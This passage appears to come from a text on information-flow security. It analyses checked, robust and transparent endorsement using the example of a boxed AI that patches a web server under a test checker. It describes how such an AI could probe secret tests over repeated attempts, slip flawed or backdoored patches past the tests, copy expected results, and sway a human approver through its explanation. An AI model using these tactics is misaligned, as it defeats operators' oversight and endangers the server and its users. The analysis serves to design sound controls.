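Askarov and Myers use the term "checked endorsement" for the kind of exception a checker makes. A program tests an untrusted value and treats it as trusted only if it passes. Services do this when they filter a database query before running it, or accept a new password from someone who knows the old one. Askarov and Myers's security condition concerns the attacker's control over released secrets. It compares attacks but excludes any that gets a different value past the test, so it does not restrict the attacker's choice among passing values. It still compares attacks whose values both fail, and the attacker must not gain control by choosing between those values.

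Suppose a company asks a boxed AI to patch a bug in its web server's code. A checker applies the patch to a copy of the server, runs secret tests and returns pass or fail to the operator and the AI. The AI gets at most 20 attempts, and the operator installs the first patch that passes. The table shows what a well-built system can guarantee at each step.

| Step | Confidentiality reading (company's secrets to the AI) | Integrity reading (AI to the live server) |
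|---|---|---|
| Operator sends the faulty code | The AI learns the code but nothing about the tests | Nothing to prevent, since trusted data may go to the AI |
| AI writes a patch | The AI learns nothing new | The server runs as if the AI did not exist |
| Checker returns a verdict | The AI learns at most 4.4 bits about the tests in 20 attempts | The AI can affect the verdict, but not the checker's code or tests |
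| Operator installs a patch that passed | The AI learns nothing more unless the server can send data back to it | Only a patch that passed reaches the server |

The figure of 4.4 bits holds only if the verdicts' timing reveals nothing. The first pass comes on one of 20 attempts or not at all, so there are 21 possible outcomes, and the base-2 logarithm of 21 is about 4.4. Having only 21 outcomes limits how much the AI can learn, as publishing only the parity did, but here the AI chooses what it learns about. It can submit a patch that works except when a request is empty. If the patch fails, the AI learns that the tests probably cover empty requests and tries a flaw somewhere else. If it passes, the operator installs the flawed patch.

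If an AI submits 20 flawed patches and each has an independent 10% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 88%. Robust declassification forbids releasing the test verdicts while the patches are untrusted, because the patches determine what the verdicts reveal. A programmer can satisfy this rule by endorsing each patch before the tests run, but the AI still gets 20 attempts. Allowing only one attempt would reduce the risk to 10%.

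A patch could also cheat by opening the file of expected test results and returning them. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a similar attack on a password checker that accepts a guess labeled as secret. Malicious code passes the stored password to the checker as the guess, which logs in an attacker who does not know the password. Transparent endorsement forbids the test checker to treat the patch's copied results as trusted, because the AI could not have read them. Strictly applied, it also forbids secret test inputs, since the patch's outputs depend on those too. The company could instead endorse the text of the patch, which the AI can read. The patch would then be labeled as trusted code, and the labels would not show that it had opened the file, so the company should keep the expected results where the patch cannot reach them.

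Installing a patch must violate strict noninterference, because a patch that changed nothing would not fix the bug. Intransitive noninterference can still show that nothing from the AI reaches the server without going through the checker, provided the operator installs the exact copy the checker tested. If every patch fails the check, the server stays as it was, whatever the patches contained, so the AI can leave the bug in place but cannot otherwise affect the server.

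The verdict on a patch is only one bit, but if the patch passes, all of it goes into the server. A patch of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, contains 8,000 bits. Even if only one text in a billion passed the tests, the AI could choose among roughly 2^7,970 patches, and some of them might give an intruder a way in that no test covers. As with the valve, safety depends on which patches can pass, so the guarantee here is only as strong as the tests. If the company's engineers had instead prepared three acceptable repairs and asked the AI only to pick one, the worst possible result would be the worst of the three.

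Once the patch is running, the AI's code may handle customers' records. The checker could have required a proof of noninterference from the records to the server's public pages. Within the limits of its model, that proof would protect the records regardless of who wrote the code. The integrity reading has no corresponding proof that the server does its job, as the sabotaged `add` method showed.

A person who approves patches has the same place in the policy as an automatic test. Intransitive noninterference can show that no patch reaches the server without that person's approval, but it cannot show which patches the person will approve, and nobody can test a person's judgment on every possible patch. Unlike an automatic test, a person may also read the AI's explanation of a patch, so the AI can try to win approval through the explanation instead of the code.
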